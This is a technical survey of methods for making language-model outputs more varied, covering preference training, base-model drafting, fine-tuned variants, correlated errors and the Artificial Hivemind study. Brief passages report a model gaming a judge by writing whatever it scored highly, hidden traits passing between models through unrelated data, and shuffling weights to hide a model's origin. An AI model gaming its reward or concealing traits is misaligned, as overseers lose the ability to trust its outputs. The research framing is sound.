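The usual way to build the pairs for preference training is to set the best answer against the worst. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, change only how the pairs are chosen. For each request they sample many answers and score them with a reward model. Those within a set distance of the top score form one group, and those within the same distance of the bottom form another. The favoured answer is the most unusual one in the top group,

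$$y_c = \arg\max_{y \in Y_c} D(y, Y_c),$$

and the discouraged answer is the most ordinary one in the bottom group. The measure $D$ of unusualness can be the model's own probability for an answer, the frequency of its words, or the verdict of another language model. The training that follows is standard direct preference optimization.

In the test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to give a random person's first name, birthplace and job 10,000 times. The original model named more than a tenth of these people Astrid. The new training raised the share of distinct names, cities and jobs by up to 30% over the original model and up to 46% over standard preference training. It also produced higher-quality answers than standard preference training. On a story-idea task, variety rose by about 75%, with similar win rates against other models' answers.

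The reward model's scores determine which rare answers count as good. Training would favour the ward-bed plan for being unusual if its score were just above the cut, but could never favour it if the score were just below, however rare the plan was. Song lists related methods, including one that gives more weight to unique answers and one that rewards novelty and surprise alongside usefulness. All of them are exposed to the problem that Lee and colleagues met when they rewarded varied solutions to mathematics problems and the model learned to write whatever the judge scored highly.

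More recent work tries to let users turn on variety. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model so that changing a special token changes the kind of answer it gives. *PRISM* (2026) trains a model that users can steer to vary its answers. In mathematics and programming, this kept variety from collapsing during later reinforcement learning, which can only improve on approaches the model still tries.

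### More of the same model

All of these methods bring out answers that one model can already produce. Training adds information to the weights, but these methods use it mainly to shift probability among answers, and the prompts add at most a cue. Jang and colleagues state that their own prompts cannot add options that the model's prior excludes. If the model has never linked crowded emergency departments to full wards, a list, random string or probability limit is unlikely to produce that link. Answers from a single call may also share an early mistake, because the model's input for the fifth plan includes the first four.

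The tests would seldom reveal such a gap, because they mostly count distinct stories, names or jokes and check that quality holds up. The coverage tests come closest, since they count the valid answers a model leaves out, but they work only for questions with a known list of answers, such as the US states. None of the tests checks for dangers that every proposal overlooks, such as the risk that some patients discharged earlier will come back sicker.

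## Pretrained base models as generators of ideas

The methods so far start from an aligned model and try to recover variety that alignment training removed. A designer can instead use the base model, which learned from the writing of millions of authors with differing views. When it continues a document about hospital waiting times, its plans should come closer to the blend of speakers described in the section on personas. One draft may read like an emergency doctor's and the next like an angry patient's.

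A base model has also had no preference training. In the earlier example, that training turned an even split between triage and early discharge into 98–2 in favor of triage. Five drafts from the model before training would include early discharge at least once 97% of the time, compared with less than 10% for five drafts from the trained model.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, compared a base model with its aligned version on open-ended chat requests. Out of ten answers to each request, Llama-3-8B gave an average of 8.1 different ones, and its aligned version gave 2.6. But a reward model scored the base model's answers at 1.28 on average and the aligned model's at 7.62. Much of the extra variety was therefore of little use.

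Base models also seem to imitate people better than aligned models do. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compared many models with records of human behaviour, and the base model matched people better than its aligned version did in almost every direct comparison.

### Random numbers, games and poems

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the Llama-3.1 base model, at 8 or 70 billion weights, to four aligned versions of the same model, so any difference had to come from the later training. One version had been trained only to imitate example answers, while the others had been through preference training or a longer sequence of stages.

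Each model first gave 1,500 random whole numbers from 0 to 10. By a standard measure, the aligned models' answers were about ten or more times as far from an even spread as the base model's. Meta's own aligned version answered 7 most of the time. The gap did not close even when the temperature of the smaller aligned models was raised until their next token was at least as uncertain as the base model's, because much of the added randomness went into invalid answers.

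When the models wrote ten numbers in a row, the aligned models' choices became far more even, and three of the four large aligned models were more even than the base model. This was because they avoided repeats. Random sequences of ten most often contain three repeated numbers, as the base model's did, while the aligned models' sequences most often contained none. Avoiding repeats is useful to a designer who wants varied proposals, so a base model's advantage is probably larger across separate requests than within a single list.

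West and Potts then had the models play rock paper scissors and hide-and-seek against a program that had access to their probabilities and always countered the most likely move. The scores are the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

| Game | Best possible | Base, 8B | Aligned, 8B | Base, 70B | Aligned, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock paper scissors | 0 | −21.6 | −25.4 to −40.1 | −15.0 | −21.3 to −50.1 |
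| Hide-and-seek | 71.4 | 33.8 | −13.0 to −55.2 | 51.0 | 6.2 to −38.0 |

The aligned version trained only to imitate examples usually came second to the base model, which fits the finding by Karouzos and colleagues that later training stages can further reduce variety.

The poetry test is the closest to proposing ideas. The base model and two aligned models, all with 70 billion weights, wrote four-line poems on coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. People made 720 comparisons between pairs of poems, judging originality, pleasantness or simple preference. A base-model poem ranked first for originality on all four topics and for pleasantness on none. One ranked first for preference on one topic, although the base model's poems had the lowest median rank there. All five of one aligned model's poems about sleep began with the word "Softly". The base model's winning poem on coffee opened with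 adenosine, the molecule whose effects caffeine blocks.

The contest was small, with four topics and five poems per model. Its scoring does suit a set of proposals, though, because only the best poem counted, and judges likewise need only one good plan. Preference correlated with pleasantness (0.34) but hardly at all with originality (−0.08). If people judging hospital plans have similar tastes, they may not choose an unusual plan even when a base model supplies one.

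### A base model drafts and an aligned model rewrites

Base models don't follow instructions well, so they usually write only the first draft. *BARE* (Zhu, Asawa and colleagues, 2025) uses this design to generate training data. The base model's prompt is the start of a document, with a sentence announcing some examples of school mathematics problems, three real problems, and a marker that opens the next example, so the most likely continuation is a fourth problem. An aligned model then receives each draft separately, with instructions to correct errors and match the style of the examples without changing the theme.

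They generated 1,000 problems with each of several methods, measured how similar the problems were, and trained a small model on each set. To check quality, they showed GPT-4o each generated problem with three real ones and asked it to pick the worst. The more often it failed to pick the generated problem, the more convincing the problems were, and random guessing would fail 75% of the time. Before training, the small model solved 21.8% of the test problems.

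| Who wrote the problems | Mean cosine similarity | GPT-4o failed to pick it out | Small model after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned Llama | 0.421 | 51% | 17.8% |
| Base Llama | 0.313 | 44% | 22.4% |
| Base Llama, rewritten by aligned Llama | 0.305 | 54% | 29.8% |
| Base Llama, rewritten by GPT-4o | 0.302 | 64% | 35.8% |
| Aligned Llama, rewritten by GPT-4o | 0.421 | 70% | 30.8% |

A second table in the paper gives 22.4% instead of 17.8% for the aligned model alone, so the smaller gaps deserve little weight. Rewriting improved the problems but barely changed how similar they were, whichever model had written the drafts, so the variety has to be there in the first draft. The problems in the last row were individually the most convincing, but they trained the small model less well than those in the row above, which suggests that the extra variety in that row helped.

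Prompting can bring an aligned model's variety closer to a base model's than Zhu and colleagues' summary implies. When GPT-4o wrote several emails in one reply, their mean similarity was 0.363, against 0.350 for the base model's emails. With persona prompts, GPT-4o's mathematics problems had a mean similarity of 0.308, slightly below the base model's 0.313. Zhu and colleagues attribute the persona result to "flavor text", such as the hobbies of the people in the problem. That is plausible, but flavour text could also be lowering the base model's similarity score.

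For the hospital, the manager would begin a document with "The following are plans that hospitals submitted for reducing waiting times", add three short plans, and end with "Plan 4" for the base model to continue. Thirty continuations might include ten usable ones, which an aligned model would rewrite in the same format. The aligned model could instead select the best drafts without changing their content. This would avoid smoothing out what is unusual in a plan, but it needs more drafts, and the aligned model is likely to choose the kind of plan it would have written itself.

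### Two models share the writing of one answer

Wang and colleagues let the two models write the same answer together. Their method, Base-Aligned Model Collaboration, works because a base model and its aligned version agree on most next tokens, so either can usually carry on from the other's words. The aligned model writes the first token. From then on, at the end of each word, a rule picks the model that writes next. The best rule they found checks these conditions from the top:

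$$m_t = \begin{cases} \text{aligned} & \text{if the likely next token is punctuation or formatting} \\ \text{base} & \text{if } \max_{y}\, p_{\text{base}}(y \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) < \gamma \\ \text{aligned} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The user sets the threshold $\gamma$. Suppose it is 0.3 and the answer so far reads "To cut waiting times, the hospital should". The base model's most likely next word might have a probability of only 0.12, so the base model writes the next word, perhaps "discharge". A few words later, after "before", the base model might give "noon" a probability of 0.7, so the aligned model takes over. The base model therefore chooses words where an answer could continue in several ways, and at those points the aligned model often puts nearly all its probability on one word. Consistent with this, rules based on the aligned model's uncertainty worked less well.

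When $\gamma$ is near 0, the aligned model writes nearly all the text, and the base model writes more as $\gamma$ increases. In one set of sample stories about a girl and her dog, the dog was a golden retriever called Max at thresholds up to 0.3 and was called Spot from 0.6.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on short requests with many valid answers, real chat requests and long stories, with ten answers per request. The baselines included running each model alone at several temperatures, asking for new answers in one conversation, paraphrasing the request, pooling five answers from each model, and averaging the two models' probabilities. Another baseline, Nudging, has the aligned model insert occasional words while the base model writes.

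They paired 11 measures of variety with 2 of quality and summed up each method with two numbers. Coverage is the area under a method's curve of variety against quality as its setting changes, so a high value means good results across many settings. Dominance is the share of the best available trade-offs that a method supplies. The averages for variety of meaning were:

| Method | Coverage | Dominance |
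|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 0.098 | 16.0% |
| Aligned model alone | 0.104 | 29.2% |
| Nudging | 0.247 | 9.9% |
| Base-Aligned Model Collaboration | 0.360 | 40.5% |

The aligned model alone had higher dominance on variety of wording, 49.0% against 24.9%, which Wang and colleagues attribute to long, poor texts at high temperature. Four expert annotators found the shared answers more varied than the aligned model's for 79% of the short requests and 64% of the chat requests. They also rated the quality of the shared answers higher, at 4.04 against 2.83 out of 5 on the short requests. But the annotators' agreement about variety was only fair.

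Including a base model seems to matter more than the rule that divides the writing between models. When a random choice replaced the rule on the short requests, overall coverage fell only from 0.474 to 0.451, though the random version supplied fewer of the best trade-offs. When two aligned Llama models shared the writing under the same rule, coverage was 0.014.

The gains are less certain for long texts. On stories, Nudging had slightly higher coverage for variety of meaning (0.194 against 0.174), and the aligned model alone had higher dominance (41.2% against 24.2%). *CreativeInstruct* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) later tested the method on stories with four pairs of models. A language model reduced each story to a graph of its events and estimated how many edits would turn one graph into another. By this measure, the shared stories had more varied plots than the aligned model's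 for two pairs and less varied plots for the other two.

Sahu and colleagues then trained the aligned model on 12,000 of the jointly written answers, with markers around the passages that came from the base model. The trained model writes the markers itself, switches into a looser style between them, and needs no second model when in use. For all five models tested, the trained version wrote more varied plots than the original aligned model, but relevance to the request fell. People rated the trained model's stories the more creative in 70.3% of comparisons.

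### Where base-model drafts fail

Base models fail most often by producing a draft that doesn't answer the request. Zhu and colleagues didn't give their base models elaborate prompts because such models struggle to follow complex instructions. A manager who needs a plan that fits a fixed budget and adds no staff can't count on a base model to meet either condition.

Worked examples help, but a base model may copy them. On a set of programming questions, the base model repeated phrases from the three examples in its prompt, and its outputs were more alike than the aligned model's (0.468 against 0.389). If the three plans in the manager's document all concern triage, "Plan 4" probably will too, which doesn't help a designer looking for neglected ideas. The examples therefore need to be as different as the manager can make them.

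Drafts can also be false. In one case from *BARE*, the base model wrote a mathematics problem and answered it incorrectly, and the aligned editor corrected the answer. Arithmetic is easy to check, but an editor is less likely to notice that a draft cites a trial that never took place, and polishing the prose would make the false citation more convincing.

A base model produces varied content because it imitates all kinds of authors, which also creates a risk of unsafe content. Some of those authors are managers who cheat, so one of its plans might be to record patients as "seen" when a clerk greets them. In the drafting design, the editor reads the whole plan and can reject it. When two models share the writing, the whole answer can be checked only once it is written, so a filter has to come afterwards. Wang and colleagues warn that more diverse output may include more harmful output, recommend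 standard filters, and say their method isn't meant for high-stakes uses.

Sharing can also cut an answer short, as when a reply to a request for a joke ended after "Here's one for ya" because the model that took over stopped there. On the same hardware, the shared method took about 23 seconds per answer, compared with 10 for the aligned model, and needed twice the memory.

Editing by an aligned model can reduce the variety of a base model's drafts. Mathematics problems kept their variety after editing, but emails lost some of theirs. The base model's emails had a mean similarity of 0.350, compared with 0.450 for the aligned model's. When the aligned model rewrote the base drafts, their similarity rose to 0.406, which removed more than half of the base model's advantage. GPT-4o kept nearly all of the advantage when it edited the emails (0.356). But when it rewrote the same base model's newsgroup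 posts, similarity rose from 0.162 to 0.285, above the 0.246 of posts that the aligned Llama wrote from scratch. Designers should therefore measure variety before and after editing.

There is similar evidence from human writing. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compared people's revisions of essays with revisions by three aligned models. The models changed the mix of words far more, in one case nearly three times as much, and replaced each writer's characteristic vocabulary with their own. Changing the words doesn't always change the idea, but revising "get the porters to clear beds by ten" to "optimise patient flow" would lose the plan.

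Finally, many base models are not available. Because Qwen3 32B has no public base version, Sahu and colleagues trained its aligned version on text from an older pair of models. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* notes that the latest Qwen generations lack base versions in the larger sizes. This is less of a problem for the drafting design, because the editor can be a closed model that sees only finished drafts, as GPT-4o did. The drafter must still be an open base model, and it may know less than the editor.

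### Why the pair are not independent proposers

A base model and its aligned version can produce very different sets of plans, even though the aligned model is the base model with updated weights. Because preference training penalises moving far from the starting model, an answer whose probability starts near zero stays there unless its reward is exceptionally high. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes the process as redistributing probability within the pretrained distribution.

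Experiments show the same continuity between base and aligned models. The base model in West and Potts's test also picked 7 more often than any other number, and alignment strengthened that bias. Jang and colleagues asked base models and their aligned versions to answer at random with stated probabilities. The base models came closer to those probabilities, with average errors of about 0.20, compared with 0.34 to 0.54 for the aligned versions. However, all three base models failed on the two uneven targets with five options. Jang and colleagues then added the weight update from alignment training to a base model a quarter at a time. The error grew with the share added, and kept growing when they added more than the full update.

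Researchers disagree about how far later training can take a model beyond its base model. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) cites some work finding that reinforcement learning adds real ability and other work finding that it mostly sharpens what the base model could already do. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) examines whether base models can do things their aligned versions cannot. It tested both on the same large set of scoring criteria, and the base models did not recover what the aligned versions could not. That test concerned applying criteria, which is a different task from proposing plans.

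A base model can therefore help with one of the two kinds of omission. If the aligned model leaves out the ward-bed plan because raters preferred plans about triage, base-model drafts may well recover it, as repeated attempts by a base model did for some TruthfulQA answers. If the pretraining text rarely linked crowded emergency departments to full wards, both models will probably miss the plan. Because the two models share so much, a manager who finds the same diagnosis in a base-model draft and an aligned model's plan has little more evidence for it than either would give alone.

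## Fine-tuned versions of one base model

Alignment training produces one fine-tuned version of a base model, but a developer can make as many versions as the budget allows. Each starts from the same weights $\theta_0$ and ends at $\theta_0 + \delta_i$. The change $\delta_i$ depends on the training examples, the reward if there is one, and the random seed, which sets details such as the order of the examples. The hospital manager could commission one version trained on discharge records, another on emergency medicine and a third on patients' complaints. Because fine-tuning alters the weights, it can add information that the base model lacked.

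### What fine-tuning changes and what it leaves

Fine-tuning mainly changes the parts of a model's behaviour that its examples exercise. A few hundred thousand well-organised answers will change a model's style, format and skill at the tasks they cover. If none of them connects crowded emergency departments with full wards, and the base model lacks that connection, its fine-tuned variants will probably lack it too.

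Habits of judgement also seem to come mostly from pretraining. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, with three random seeds per combination. They scored every variant on 32 cognitive biases. To test for anchoring, for example, they mentioned a figure such as 74% before asking how much to allocate, and measured how far the answer moved.

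The variants' scores grouped more clearly by base model than by instruction data. Separation between groups was 0.104 by base model and 0.028 by instruction data, where 0 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. Both values are low, so the groups overlapped a good deal. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned.

Fine-tuning still mattered because it strengthened some biases. In a test of how far a model's prior beliefs affect its judgement of a valid argument, instruction training moved OLMo's score from 0.04 to −0.32 and T5's from −0.03 to 0.50. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the instruction data, most OLMo variants stayed negative and most T5 variants stayed positive, so the direction of the bias depended largely on the base model.

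A developer can change a model's belief by training it on text about the subject. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) fine-tuned small models on AI-written documents that presented one animal as the one people love most, and the models came to favour that animal. With enough text, fine-tuning becomes hard to distinguish from more pretraining. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llemma, a mathematics model built from Llama 2, was trained on a further 750 billion tokens, or 37.5% as many as Llama 2 itself. Training on that much more text may well give a variant knowledge that its base model lacks.

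### Why variants are only partly independent

Suppose that each variant misses the real cause of delay at one hospital in five. At a share $g$ = 15% of hospitals, the cause lies in a gap that every variant inherited, so they all miss it. At the other 85%, each variant misses it independently with probability $q \approx 0.059$, which accounts for the rest of the one in five. The chance that all $n$ variants miss the cause is

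$$P(\text{all } n \text{ miss}) = g + (1-g)\,q^n.$$

The chance that all the variants miss the cause is 15.3% for two variants, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. For five variants it is 15.0%, compared with 0.03%, and adding more variants with the same gap cannot bring it below 15%. If the manager retrains the fifth variant on bed-occupancy records so that it no longer has the inherited gap, it still misses the cause at one hospital in five, but for reasons unrelated to the others' errors. The chance that all five miss then falls to about 3%. Training one variant to fill a particular gap therefore lowers this chance far more than training many variants with different seeds.

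### How much the errors of variants overlap

Early evidence came from reward models. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of a T5 model at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, then fine-tuned each copy with five seeds. The resulting 25 reward models of each size were about equally accurate on familiar data, but they disagreed on unfamiliar answers, and more so when they came from different pretraining runs. Groups from different pretraining runs gave more reliable scores than groups from a single run. Both kinds of group beat a single reward model, so varying only the fine-tuning seed still helped.

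Neither kind of group removed errors that all its members shared. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a summariser against a group, its summaries became too short if the group rewarded factual accuracy and too long if it rewarded summary quality. The models in these groups came from different pretraining runs, but they had learned what to reward from the same data.

Variants can disagree even when they share nearly everything. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes an experiment with ten reward models that had one frozen language model in common and differed only in their last layer. Their scores still varied substantially. But each last layer computes

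$$r_i(x, y) = w_i \cdot h(x, y),$$

where $h$ is the frozen model's list of 2,048 numbers for request $x$ and answer $y$, and $w_i$ holds that layer's own weights. If $h$ is the same for two plans, all ten models must score them equally, however important the difference between the plans. Disagreement among variants shows that they weigh the same information differently, and it says little about whether any of them has more.

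How much two copies differ depends on how early their training separates. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured this in small models that predict text one byte at a time. Some models trained separately from the start. Others shared the early part of training and then continued on the same remaining data in different orders. The researchers measured disagreement by how much the models gain from pooling their predictions:

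$$\text{disagreement} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} L(q_s) - L(q_{\text{pool}}).$$

Here $L$ is the average error in predicting what comes next, $q_s$ is the prediction of model $s$, and $q_{\text{pool}}$ combines all $S$ predictions by averaging their log probabilities. If the models make identical predictions, pooling gains nothing. If the copies share the first $b$ units of a training run of length $T$, the share of disagreement they lose, compared with separate runs, is about

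$$0.857 \left(\frac{b}{T}\right)^{0.445}.$$

Copies that split halfway through training lose about 63% of the disagreement, and copies that split with a tenth of training left lose about 82%. Even copies that share only the first 2.5% of training lose about 17%. These copies saw the same data after splitting, so variants trained on different material should keep more of their differences.

LoRA, a low-compute fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and trains only small matrices added to them, keeps less disagreement between copies than full fine-tuning does. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues made pairs of LoRA copies from a model 62.5% of the way through training, and these disagreed only a quarter to a half as much as pairs of fully fine-tuned copies from the same point. By the formula, fully fine-tuned copies from that point keep about 30% of the disagreement between separate runs,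 so the LoRA copies kept roughly 8 to 15%.

Studies of finished models support the same conclusion. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared the cases in which the safety training of 150 small models failed. The correlation was 0.984 between models fine-tuned from one base, 0.811 between models from two pretraining runs on the same data, and 0.779 between models pretrained on different data. The models from one base differed only in the order of their fine-tuning examples, so 0.984 is close to the highest correlation one would expect. Shared weights mattered much more than shared data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is consistent with this, as it found that two related Llama models gave the same wrong answer in 97% of the cases where both erred.

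The overlap was smaller in a study of models that judge which of two answers is better. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) trained two copies of Qwen-2.5-7B in the same way with different seeds. The copies' errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. The second copy added only 0.11 of an independent judge to the group.

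A shared base does not always produce the most similar errors, however. Hossain and colleagues also had each of five models judge under two prompt formats. On one dataset, a model's errors under the two formats were less correlated (0.14) than the errors of judges built on different models (0.21). On another dataset, the correlation was 0.19 higher for judges with the same model. Prompt formats can give a model opposite habits, which makes its errors differ without adding knowledge. These figures are for judgements and next-token predictions, and written plans might overlap more or less.

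### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Copies of one base model can also pass traits to one another through text unrelated to those traits, an effect that Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025 and called subliminal learning. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) gives a simple example. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that its favourite colour is emerald and have it write sequences of numbers. A "student" model then trains on the numbers without seeing the instruction. When asked for its favourite colour afterwards, the student is often more likely than before to name emerald or a related colour.

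In the original work, as Tang and colleagues summarise it, the teacher favoured an animal, and the researchers filtered its output to remove any explicit reference to that animal. The preference still passed to a student with the same base model, but not between models that had started from different random weights.

The theoretical explanation relies on the shared starting point. Suppose fine-tuning gave the teacher a small change $\delta_T$, so its weights are $\theta_0 + \delta_T$, while the student is still at $\theta_0$. The student then takes one small training step toward the teacher's outputs on some text. With squared error, the step is approximately

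$$\delta_S = \eta\, J^\top J\, \delta_T, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta_S \cdot \delta_T = \eta\, \lVert J \delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0,$$

where $J$ lists how much each output changes with each weight, and $\eta$ is the step size. The student's step never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the text is about. If the student starts from other weights, its $J$ is different and most of the gap between the two models' outputs has nothing to do with $\delta_T$, so the guarantee disappears.

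*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports a control in which the teacher and student had different base models. An OLMo model trained on numbers from a Qwen teacher, and a Qwen model trained on numbers from an OLMo teacher, for three animals each. In four of the six tests, the student named the teacher's animal less often than before training. The largest rise was from 11.9% to 13.2%.

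Tang and colleagues later found that a shared base is not necessary, though it helps a great deal when the student learns from numbers. They trained many students with different settings and counted those that favoured the teacher's animal more than every student in a control group.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
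| Pythia, same base model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same base model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and pretraining data | 37% | 2.5 |

The Pythia models are tiny by current standards, with 160 million weights. Their strongest transfers between different bases often came after training long enough to damage the student's language.

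Researchers still disagree about what carries the trait. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites earlier work that traced most of the transfer to the few positions where teachers with different traits would have predicted different tokens. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites findings that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the signal. But when Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that preserved only how often each number appeared, 40 to 92% of the transfer survived in Pythia and 5 to 36% in OLMo.

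When students learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities instead of its sampled text, they all shifted toward the teacher's animal, and students with the same base as the teacher no longer had a consistent lead. Full probabilities carry much more information than sampled text, because they include the teacher's probability for the animal's name even in text that never mentions it.

Designers take a risk when they use one variant to write training data for another. If the emergency-medicine variant has an unnoticed preference for plans that avoid conflict with senior doctors, the discharge variant could pick it up by training on that variant's case summaries, even if a reviewer would find them harmless. Training on the output of another developer's model can also make models more alike.

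### Testing whether two models come from one training run

A designer who downloads two models may not know whether they share a base, and comparing their outputs is an unreliable way to find out. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues found that the next-token probabilities of CodeLlama, a programming model fine-tuned from Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2's than those of two independently trained models did. They therefore compare the models' weights.

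Their test relies on the fact that the hidden units in a layer, which compute its intermediate values, have no natural order, so shuffling them together with the weights connected to them doesn't change the model's output. Fine-tuning adjusts the units without moving them, so similar units stay in the same positions in a model and its fine-tuned copy. In two models that began from separate random weights, similar units would share positions only by chance.

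For each layer, the test compares the weights of every unit in one model with those of every unit in the other, using cosine similarity, and finds the best one-to-one matching. If $\pi(i)$ is the match for unit $i$ among $h$ units, the rank correlation

$$r = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{h} (\pi(i) - i)^2}{h(h^2 - 1)}$$

shows how well the matching preserves positions. With four units, a copy would match 1, 2, 3, 4 to 1, 2, 3, 4, which gives $r = 1$. Matching them to 3, 1, 4, 2 gives squared differences of 4, 1, 1 and 4, and $r = 0$. The test converts $r$ into a p-value, the probability of so orderly a matching if the two models had started independently, and combines the p-values of all layers. A tiny result means that the models almost certainly share an origin.

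This test identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 pairs formed by 21 models with the Llama 7B design. These included Llama 2 and Llemma, despite Llemma's long extra training. The p-values for related pairs were too small for a computer to store in the usual format. Those for Llama 2 paired with four unrelated models ranged from 0.16 to 0.60.

Someone can hide a model's origin from this test by shuffling the hidden units before release. A second version matches the units twice, using two sets of internal values that any shuffling must reorder in the same way, and checks whether the two matchings agree. This version also works on models of different designs, and it showed which layers Meta had reused from Llama 3.1 8B in the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. Its output behaves like a p-value in practice, but the researchers have not proved that it is one.

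Both versions of the test require the weights, so a designer cannot use them on closed models. Neither can distinguish a parent and its fine-tuned copy from two copies of the same parent. The most serious limit is that "independent" refers only to the random starting weights, so two models count as independent even if they trained on identical data or one learned from the other's outputs. When the researchers trained two OLMo models on the same dataset from different random starts, the test correctly treated them as independent. Yet in the study by Chang and colleagues, the failures of models from separate runs on the same data had a correlation of 0.811. A low p-value is therefore good evidence that two proposers share gaps, but a high one doesn't show that their errors are independent.

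### When variants are worth using

The main advantage of variants is that fine-tuning costs far less than pretraining a second model. With LoRA, the variants can share one copy of the frozen weights and store only their small additions. Variants also tend to be about equally capable, as the 25 reward models were on familiar data. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out that when members differ in ability, pooling them may improve on the average member without improving on the best one.

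Training can also give variants different roles. Singer and Garzino Demo argue that a successful research community needs some members who follow the evidence cautiously and others who pursue unlikely ideas, because one person can seldom do both well. Their argument is about groups in general, but fine-tuning is a natural way to apply it. The manager could reward one variant for plans that resemble proven ones and another for untried plans, or train reward models on the preferences of nurses, patients and finance staff. Variants trained this way will probably rank the same options differently, which helps when the base model can already produce the best plan but rarely does.

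Training variants simply to differ is less promising. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues added a penalty that pushed the models in a group to disagree. Disagreement rose at every model size, but the individual models became worse, which largely cancelled the benefit.

The main argument against variants is that a flaw in the base model can affect them all, including any that serve as critics. If the base model treats crowding as a triage problem, a cautious variant may propose a proven triage plan and a bold one an untried triage plan, and a critic from the same base may approve both. The manager can reduce this risk by choosing training data that covers what the base model lacks. Before any training, it would be sensible to question the base model about each stage of a patient's journey, from arrival to discharge, and then build the variants around the stages where its answers are weakest.

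## How alike the proposals of separately trained models are

Models fine-tuned from the same base model inherit its gaps, so a designer may prefer to collect proposals from several companies' models. But if those models answer open-ended questions alike, a hospital manager who consults seven of them may get much the same plan from each.

### The Artificial Hivemind study

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, made the best-known case that separately trained models answer alike. They built Infinity-Chat, a collection of 26,070 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot, including requests for poems, essay topics, personal advice and product ideas. Moon and colleagues later tested personas on the same collection. To check that the requests were open-ended, Jiang, Chai and colleagues showed each of 100 requests to three raters. For 89 of them, a majority of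 the raters judged that there were several valid answers.

More than 70 models then answered 100 of the requests 50 times each. The researchers compared embeddings of the answers by cosine similarity. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as close, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair.

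Jiang and colleagues used a second measure to test whether the models could be told apart. For each request, they pooled the answers of 25 models and picked out the 50 most similar ones. If every model had its own way of answering, all 50 would come from a single model. On average, they came from about eight models.

The researchers' main example was a request for a metaphor involving time. They described the answers as falling into two clusters, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which time is a weaver. Answers to more open requests were only slightly more varied. Average similarity was 0.800 for requests that at least one rater thought had more than 20 reasonable answers, compared with 0.837 for the rest. Rewording a request without changing its meaning also made little difference.

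### What a re-examination changed

In 2026, critics re-examined the study, partly using the original answers, which Jiang and colleagues had shared with them. They objected mainly to its baseline, which was the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, about 0.1. Any two sensible answers to one request share a topic, a language and a rough length, so they will be much more similar than that even if their ideas differ.

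The critics therefore measured pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They sorted the answers by idea in two ways, first by grouping their embeddings and then by having a language model read the texts.

| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas (grouped by embedding) | 0.72 | 32% |
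| Same request, different ideas (labelled by a language model) | 0.70 | 20% |

A similarity of 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two answers contain the same idea. Some of the effect remains, though. In the original study, 61.2% of same-request pairs scored above 0.8 even under sampling settings meant to increase variety, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas.

A rough calculation shows how much likeness this leaves. Let $s$ be the share of pairs that express the same idea and $f$ the share of different-idea pairs that pass 0.8. Even if every same-idea pair passes, the total can reach 61.2% only if

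$$s + (1-s)f \ge 0.612, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s \ge \frac{0.612 - f}{1 - f}.$$

With $f = 0.32$ this gives at least 43%, and with $f = 0.20$ at least 52%. The calculation is only approximate because it combines figures from different sets of answers, but it suggests that about half or more of the pairs shared an idea.

The critics also disputed the two clusters. They collected 750 new metaphors about time from 15 models made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and had a language model label the images in each. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers. The next most common images were a sculptor (18%), a pickpocket (16%) and a weaver (14%), followed by a long tail of rarer ones. Much of this tail came from a few models that listed several metaphors instead of giving one. Of the 37 images, 26 never appeared in an answer that gave a single metaphor. In the original study's answers from 43 models,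 a river appeared in 90% and weaving in only 3%.

This corrects the description but doesn't show that the answers were more varied, since one image in 80 to 90% of answers is at least as narrow as two clusters. A stronger objection is that time was an unusually favourable example for the hivemind claim. When the critics measured how varied each model's own answers were on 12 topics, time was the least varied.

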